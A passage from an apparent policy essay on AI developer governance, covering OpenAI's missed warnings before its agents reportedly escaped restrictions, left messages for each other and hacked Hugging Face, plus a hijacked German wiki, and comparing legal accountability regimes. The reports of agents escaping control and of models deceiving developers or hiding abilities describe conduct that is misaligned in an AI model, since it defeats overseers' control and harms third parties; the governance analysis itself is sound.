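Whether OpenAI "knew" depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, OpenAI knew about the message board and the internet access in late May, because some of its staff did. The identification doctrine requires that somebody at the top knew, and no published evidence shows that anyone at that level did before 20 July. The known facts suggest that OpenAI failed to put its staff's observations together, but they don't rule out that somebody senior understood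 the danger and accepted it.

An outside review could not settle this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings came earlier, in May, June and early July. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) adds that the reviewers did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or determine when the company became aware of the agents' behaviour.

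The public also doesn't know whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the earlier failures, as Not For Private Gain points out. In its first public statement (2026), on 21 July, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls. The SSC also oversaw the review of the incident. If its members had been told about the earlier failures, they should explain why the tests continued; otherwise, OpenAI's managers should explain why a committee that oversees safety across the company was left out.

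OpenAI has admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It promised clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The technical report outlines these rules but doesn't include a deadline for telling the SSC, so managers could follow them and still inform the committee too late for it to intervene.

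### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, less than two weeks after discovering the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) covered the report for The Next Web in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added the denial the next day and admitted that the outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

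Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate areas of risk. OpenAI says the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team.

The arrangement could speed up warnings, because a specialist who works alongside the cybersecurity researchers may hear about a problem sooner than a separate team would. But the signs in May and June concerned both security and the models' behaviour, and did not clearly belong to one specialist. If the specialists no longer meet as a team, Jain may be the only person able to connect what they see. The specialists' independence also depends on whether Jain or the research managers decide their pay and promotion, and OpenAI has not said who does.

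### Ways around the chain of command

An employee whose manager dismisses a warning needs another way to report it. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which included a hotline for anonymous reports. Earlier that year, journalists had revealed that the company pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer.

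In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a process for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need no further investigation within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, though larger cases can take longer. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

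These leaders therefore control what happens to a report after an employee makes it. In an earlier case, OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring but chose not to disclose it, Reuters reported. OpenAI said the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. An employee who disagreed with that judgement would have needed a way to reach someone else.

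California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish or silence an employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

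Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such concerns. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. In the invented case, the engineer could have used this channel, and the head of safety could not lawfully have kept the report from the board.

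But the law might not have helped at OpenAI in 2026. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude a researcher who notices something strange. In May, few people would have thought that agents leaving messages for each other could contribute to 50 deaths. The quarterly deadline is also slow, since only about six weeks passed between the first observations and the attack. The attorney general will begin publishing anonymised summaries of employees' reports in 2027, so there are no public figures yet on how often employees use the law.

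The known cases of employees at AI companies bypassing their managers mostly involve informal routes. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified in 2025 that he had sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo warning about Sam Altman's conduct. The directors had the formal power to act on the memo, and after receiving it they dismissed Altman in 2023.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, said the human resources department warned him after he shared a memo about poor security with board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak and denied that the memo was the reason. Two months later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts,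 which SB 53 partly provides.

Other employees have raised their concerns publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that lawmakers who questioned OpenAI that week appeared to be responding partly to his resignation. A public resignation can draw attention quickly, but the company loses an employee who was willing to object, and that person can no longer see what happens inside it.

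Research on hotlines at ordinary companies suggests that frequent reports aren't a bad sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied data from a large hotline provider. They found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in both. The hotlines may have helped managers fix problems early, or staff at well-run companies may be more willing to speak up. If an AI developer's hotline receives no reports, the reason may just be that employees don't trust it.

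### Risk officers in American banks

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, provides some of the best evidence on whether the standing of risk staff makes a difference. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and scored the strength and independence of each bank's risk management every year. The score reflected whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

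They measured each bank's "tail risk", the average loss on its shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with higher scores in one year had lower tail risk in the next. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), by Vincent Aebi and colleagues, found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board, rather than to the chief executive, performed better in the crisis.

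Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this by comparing each bank with itself over time, but they could not randomly assign risk officers to banks. Their results are therefore good evidence of a link but weaker evidence that the officers caused it.

The finding about standing probably carries over to AI developers, since a safety leader with a senior position and direct access to the board is harder to ignore. Developers could publish the safety leader's rank, reporting line and pay relative to the head of research, so that outsiders could check the leader's standing. The finding about risk carries over less well. Banks have long records of loans and losses, and a bad loan hurts the bank itself. AI developers have little experience of severe accidents, and their share price might not reflect the danger until it was too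 late. Much of the harm could also fall on outsiders, so a risk officer who is good at protecting the company may still miss dangers to everyone else.

### What Boeing's leaders did not hear

The inquiries into Boeing's 737 MAX, the aircraft involved in two fatal crashes, show how a warning can fail to reach a company's senior leaders. In 2017 Boeing's engineers discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. The company decided that this did not affect safety and planned to fix it in 2020. According to Boeing, its senior leaders learned of the problem only after the first crash, in October 2018. They therefore had no chance to question the delay before the crash, though a working alert might not have prevented it.

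The House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, describes other warnings that went no further. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a fault in the flight-control software later involved in both crashes, and considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to do safety work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of such employees said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

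In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme to recommend halting production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Production continued. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, and in February 2019 to the board, less than a month before the second crash. His case shows that an employee can take a warning as far as the board and still not get the company to stop. It doesn't prove that listening to him would have saved lives, because investigators did not blame either crash on the factory problems he described.

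Boeing later improved its formal reporting, partly because of the shareholder lawsuit that followed the crashes. But in 2024, an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that some employees were confused about how to report safety concerns and doubted that the system would protect them from retaliation.

The Boeing evidence applies fairly well to AI developers on who judges a warning. At both Boeing and OpenAI, staff below the top decided that a problem did not require urgent action, and the people above them did not get to examine that judgement. A developer could require staff to tell the SSC or an equivalent committee whenever a model gets past its restrictions, even if they think the problem is minor. The comparison works less well for recognising the danger. Boeing's engineers knew what the alert was supposed to do and could tell it was broken, while OpenAI's staff were watching behaviour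 that few people had seen before. They would need to report things they didn't yet understand, and the committee would need enough expertise to tell which reports mattered.

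## Laws that require developers to assign responsibility

Until recently, AI developers could decide for themselves whether to make anyone responsible for a severe risk. The European Union now expects the makers of the most capable models to divide the work of managing, monitoring, auditing and overseeing such risks among different parts of the company. California requires large developers to publish a description of their internal governance and can fine them for breaking their own safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. These laws all impose a version of Teubner's duty to organize, but they differ in how much discretion they give the company.

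### Four jobs under the EU's code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with severe risks. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

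Commitment 8 of this chapter requires a company to define responsibilities for systemic risk at every level. The company can fit these responsibilities to its own structure, but it is presumed to comply under the Code if it assigns four jobs as follows.

| Job | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
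| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping to manage risk, checking how others do it and carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
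| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | A chief auditor or similar, with an internal audit team and outside auditors where appropriate |

This is close to the three lines of defence, with a board committee above them. With the head of research as a risk owner, the person who most wants to train a new model cannot treat its dangers as the safety team's problem. The rule that the monitoring executive must not also run research would have affected Anthropic in 2025, when Jared Kaplan was both its Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer. Anthropic could have complied by giving the monitoring job to someone else or by persuading the regulator that its arrangement was suitable.

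The Code also requires the company's leadership to make sure that people in these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A regulator could use this to ask whether the part-time members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) have anyone to help them read test results. Another measure calls for a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of evidence for it, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so, or incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Such evidence is more useful to a regulator than a company's statement that it values safety.

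A company that signs the Code must describe its division of responsibilities in its safety framework and notify the European Commission's AI Office of the framework. It must also give the Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market, and can remove information only where national security law requires it. The public sees much less, because the company has to publish summaries only if they are necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information.

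Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that these rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Act now lets the Commission demand information, obtain access to a model, order a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How well the Commission uses these powers will depend partly on its staff. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, hire faster and offer higher pay.

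### California's duty to describe and obey

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that the developer's published framework must cover. One is how the company sets up "internal governance practices" to ensure it carries out the rest. Another is how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

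The act doesn't require a risk officer, an audit team or a board committee. A developer whose chief executive made every safety decision alone could comply, as long as its framework described this honestly and the company followed it. The act requires much less than Commitment 8, but the description is public, so employees, journalists and investors can compare it with what the company does.

The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries. SB 53's whistleblower rules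 also give some employees a protected way to report violations.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance or fails to report a critical safety incident. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue over noncompliance. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. For a developer barely large enough for the law to cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. One such fine would matter little to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though a finding that they had broken their own safety rules could hurt them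 more.

The ban on misleading statements excuses a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the company in the invented case publishes a summary based on the edited report. The executives who approve the summary believe it, but the head of safety knows that it hides a failed test. Whether the company acted in good faith then depends on whose state of mind counts as the company's, and the act has no rule for deciding this.

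### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state has already opened registration for them. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee developers and that the attorney general could sue them. The office could ask a developer about its governance before anything goes wrong, when a prosecutor would not usually be involved.

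Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits, which begin in 2028, could fill an important gap in California's approach, because a framework is little use to a regulator who can't find out whether the company follows it. But an annual audit is too slow to stop a particular release or catch a problem that grows within weeks, as the one at OpenAI did. An auditor would be more likely to find a lasting fault, such as a monitoring executive who reports to the head of research.

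Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. In the meantime, the federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies signed a statement with President Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents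 involving its AI models*.

### What OpenAI's legal framework assigns

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets Californian and European law. It said the older Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The new framework's section on allocating responsibility is less than a page long. OpenAI makes one company in its group, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with SB 53. Another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, provides OpenAI's models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". The section refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail about release decisions.

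A regulator can learn from this which company to write to, but it only partly answers the four questions about accountability. It doesn't settle who may decide, because the section identifies no person or committee with the power to approve a release. Readers have to consult the Preparedness Framework to learn that the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. It is unclear whether the reference makes that appendix part of the framework that California can enforce. If it doesn't, OpenAI could change who approves releases without breaking the rules it filed under SB 53.

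The framework provides for staff to notify "appropriate internal teams" of safety incidents under a separate response plan. It requires the company to present material changes in the framework to the SSC and the Irish board. But it does not require the company to tell either body about failed safeguard tests or models that escape their restrictions, so both could be unaware of a violation.

The framework does better at recording the reasons for decisions. OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail, which would help anyone investigating a decision later. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and outside experts contribute recommendations "as available and appropriate", but the framework doesn't name anyone inside the company who must read the justification and can reject it.

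The framework specifies no internal consequences for the people involved. A company in the group, not its managers, would pay any California fine.

The Irish board has the most clearly assigned responsibility in this section, but its directors may have little influence. They could in principle refuse to offer a model in Europe, but they are less likely to influence training in the United States, and the parent company can normally replace them. An Irish director who wanted to delay a model would therefore need support from the American leaders whose decision they were questioning.

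OpenAI might have assigned responsibility more fully than its public document suggests. It calls the Frontier Governance Framework a summary of the framework it prepared for the EU, and the Code lets companies publish summaries. The full version may name a risk owner, a monitoring executive and an auditor. If so, the AI Office can check whether those people are independent enough, but OpenAI's employees and the public cannot.

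Other developers' documents describe particular roles in more detail. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a share in release decisions. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, separates its legal filing from its voluntary policy. In December 2025 it announced a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework names its review councils but lets them both advise on a plan and approve it. The EU's model arrangement, by contrast, separates the people who manage a risk from those who check their work.

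### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the first launch the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

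The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework. It argued that the High rating required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

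OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI had found no long-range autonomy in its tests, and its internal experts, including the SAG, agreed. It was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

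Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitutes.

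OpenAI may have intended this reading all along. But it judged its own compliance when it explained an ambiguous rule in the same document that announced the release. The SAG's judgement doesn't solve this problem, because OpenAI's leadership appoints the group. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing the clarification before it tested the model, when it did not yet know which reading would allow the release.

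California has not answered publicly. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale internal use. Until a court or the attorney general interprets the law, developers won't know whether they get the benefit of the doubt when their own rules are unclear.

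### A lawsuit that relies on older laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and had a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These allegations concern the company's internal constitution as much as its technology. Yet the complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

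One possible reason is that SB 53 fits the incident poorly. Its definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or the large-scale harm of a catastrophic risk. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody. OpenAI's legal framework also covers only some internal use.

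The state can ask for more under the older laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged conduct. The state also wants court orders to stop the practices and remove the danger. Such an order could require OpenAI to change how it monitors tests, which would affect its internal rules far more than a fine would.

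The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI OpCo LLC, the company that OpenAI made responsible for SB 53, is not a named defendant. A developer can choose which company handles its compliance, but that choice doesn't determine whom the state may sue under other laws.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other companies have had similar incidents, but their failures don't excuse OpenAI if, as the state also alleges, it withheld information by disclosing 27 incidents publicly while acknowledging more than 80 to investigators.

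### Whether fines encourage weaker rules

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague rules that are hard to break. A developer that promises to stop training at a certain threshold could owe a penalty if it continues, while a rival that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" would owe nothing for doing the same. The directors' oversight duty creates a similar incentive.

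OpenAI's two frameworks provide some support for this objection. Not For Private Gain calls the legal framework a "watered-down" version of the older Preparedness Framework and lists commitments missing from the legal framework. The legal framework omits the rule for halting development of Critical models. The Preparedness Framework also commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the legal framework provides only that OpenAI "may" seek their input. OpenAI published the legal framework three and a half months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

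The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to avoid fines. A legal filing has to cover the subjects in the statute, and a company may reasonably keep more experimental policies in a separate document that it can revise as it learns. OpenAI has also kept the older Preparedness Framework, which it could have withdrawn if it had wanted only to reduce its commitments.

Some companies also weakened their promises without the threat of a fine. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, that some developers had made their frameworks less specific or less strict without clearly explaining why. Competition is enough to explain some of these changes, and a penalty of at most $1 million is unlikely to influence developers more than the fear of falling behind a rival. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* observes that companies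 tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, including statements outside the framework the law requires. This partly guards against a developer keeping its strict promises in a document the state can't enforce. If OpenAI publicly claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it, California could argue that the claim itself broke the law. The ban does not stop OpenAI from weakening the Preparedness Framework.

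The objection is therefore strongest against a law that lets companies choose almost all of their own duties, as California's does. A legislature can keep the penalty and reduce the incentive by setting a minimum that no company can delete from its framework. Commitment 8 does some of this, because a company that follows the Code must have a risk owner even if its own documents leave the job out. Under the Code, frameworks are also expected to be "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office can object when a rule is too weak as well as when a company breaks it. An independent audit would also be more useful under such a system, because a developer whose framework promises nothing specific can pass an audit without doing anything specific.

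In August 2026, OpenAI called for an amendment to California's SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The duty would apply regardless of what a developer's own framework promised. Had it been in force, it would have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

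## Holding individual executives to account

When a large developer breaks California's AI safety law, the company pays the fine, and the executives behind the decision may lose nothing. Shareholders can sue directors and officers for failing in their oversight duty, but they rarely win. Other areas of law hold individuals responsible more directly. The problem of many hands, which the invented case illustrates, arises in all of them.

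### Whether responsibility can disappear

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson, who wrote about this problem in 1980, argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that individuals are responsible more often than they admit. He holds a person responsible for an outcome if their action or failure to act helped cause it, and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Many familiar excuses fail this test. "Someone else would have done it anyway" fails because it would excuse everyone who could have done it. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. To be responsible, an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff were under pressure to finish quickly.

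On this view, ignorance of the failed test isn't enough to excuse the chief executive in the invented case, because a head of safety who is worried about a launch date can be expected to soften reports.

Thompson accepts that the harm may still be greater than anything the individuals did. He proposes making specific people responsible for the organisation's design, so that they are to blame if they leave a dangerous fault in place. These people need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but the two requirements conflict because such knowledge often comes from long experience and friendships inside the organisation.

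In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees ask whether a group's rules can create a "responsibility void", in which nobody is responsible. They hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if the person could act autonomously, helped cause it, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Suppose two friends agree to meet, forget to say where, and go to different places. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

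They think voids are unlikely in committees, because members can usually vote differently. In the invented case, the first adviser believed that the company couldn't withdraw the model in time. The adviser could have blocked the recommendation by also voting that the tests were inadequate. Philip Pettit would excuse the adviser because they voted honestly on each question. Pettit has a point, since a safety group is not much use if its members misreport their views on the evidence. But the adviser could also have voted honestly and then told the chief executive that the model wasn't ready.

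Braham and van Hees also prove that one person must be able to dictate the outcome if a group's decision procedure guarantees two things: somebody is responsible for every feature of every outcome, and everyone who is responsible is responsible for the same features. Most organisations don't want a dictator, and culpable managers could escape if nobody were responsible for some features, so Braham and van Hees accept that different people will be responsible for different things. The head of safety would answer for hiding the failed test, and the chief executive for approving the release without asking about the weaknesses. The law still needs a way to decide what each person is responsible for.

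### The responsible corporate officer

In late 1971, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. They returned in March 1972 and found the warehouse cleaner, but some of the food was still contaminated. Acme pleaded guilty to breaking federal food law, while its president, John Park, went to trial.

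Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". Prosecutors showed the jury a company bylaw that set out the chief executive's duties. They also produced a 1970 letter in which the FDA had warned Park about similar conditions in Philadelphia, where mostly the same people were in charge of sanitation. The jury convicted Park on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court overturned the verdict, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it in *United States v. Park* (1975).

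Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, often called the Park doctrine, a prosecutor must prove three things:

- The company broke a law that requires no knowledge or intent.
- The officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly.
- The officer failed to do so.

An officer can argue that they were powerless to act, because the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". The prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to act. The doctrine generally applies only to laws that protect public health and welfare. Mondaq gives the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act as examples outside food and drugs.

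Penalties can be much heavier than Park's. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran the egg producer Quality Egg, pleaded guilty after the company sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. In 2016 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold three-month prison sentences for both men. Each was also fined $100,000, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Prison Sentence for Responsible Corporate Actors Upheld*. Judge Gruender, one of the two in the majority, agreed only because the trial court had found the DeCosters negligent. In *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, Gruender wrote that imprisoning people purely for the acts of others would raise serious constitutional concerns.

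An officer can also lose their career. Three former executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, had to pay nearly $35 million after the company misled people about the drug's risks. RAPS's *Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine Upheld* explains that the government can exclude convicted executives, and the companies that employ them, from the industry's federal business, which means few companies would hire them.

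Prosecutors seldom use the doctrine against executives of drug and medical device companies. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022) found only 13 such prosecutions since 2000, involving six companies. All 13 ended in a conviction or guilty plea. In ten, prosecutors alleged that the executive was complicit or personally involved, which the doctrine doesn't require. Daval and colleagues wanted prosecutors to use their full authority. In *No Walk in the Park* (2022), Wasserstein and Ellison, who write about FDA law, opposed a similar call for more prosecutions.

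Federal policy has since moved further away from such cases. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14294* (2025) discourages criminal enforcement of offences that require no guilty mind. The doctrine survives because the order's main provisions cover offences in regulations, and Park's offence is in a statute. Faegre Drinker's *Is This the Death Knell of Strict Liability Crimes* suggests that the FDA may still reconsider which cases it sends to prosecutors. Three lawyers whose article McGuireWoods summarises think prosecutors might instead bring more felony charges where they would once have settled for a misdemeanour.

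If an AI law adopted the doctrine and banned releasing a model after a required safeguard had failed, the chief executive in the invented case would probably be guilty. The chief executive had the power to stop the release and would have discovered the problem by asking for the original test results. The head of safety could have corrected the report, but a prosecutor would also have to show that the head of safety had the authority to prevent the release. The three advisers could only make a recommendation, so they would have a good defence.

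Under the other rules, not knowing protected the chief executive. The doctrine removes that protection, but it makes little distinction between an executive whose staff lied and one who never asked. The judge could consider the difference only at sentencing.

### Britain's senior managers regime

British regulators punished few senior bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained in 2013 that executives had claimed either that they did not know about misconduct or that they had shared the decision with everyone else. It called the second excuse the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the novel in which all the suspects commit the murder together.

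The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, makes this excuse harder to use. Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that records what they are in charge of. The bank also keeps a responsibilities map that shows how these jobs and reporting lines fit together. Regulators must approve people before they take up the most senior jobs. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was responsible for that part of the business.

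A senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their area follows the rules. Unlike the Park doctrine, the regime therefore excuses a manager who took sensible precautions and was still deceived. The regulator has to prove that the manager's steps fell short. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but abandoned this before it took effect.

### The failed migration at TSB

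The case most like an AI release decision concerns Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. The Spanish bank Sabadell had bought TSB and wanted to move it onto a new computer system. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, built the system and would run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca, and its *Final Notice* (2023) describes what he did and the reasons for the fine.

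TSB planned to move its data in November 2017. Abarca helped persuade the bank to delay when it wasn't ready, but the new schedule soon slipped too. Services that had already moved to the new system were having problems. Once TSB had moved the rest, it would be practically impossible to go back.

SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, four of which it considered critical. On 5 April 2018, with some tests unfinished, it wrote to Abarca that it was confident the system would be ready. Three of the critical subcontractors had sent SABIS assurances by then, and the fourth did so on 10 April, but all but one of these assurances came with conditions. Abarca didn't ask for an update before the board met on 18 April.

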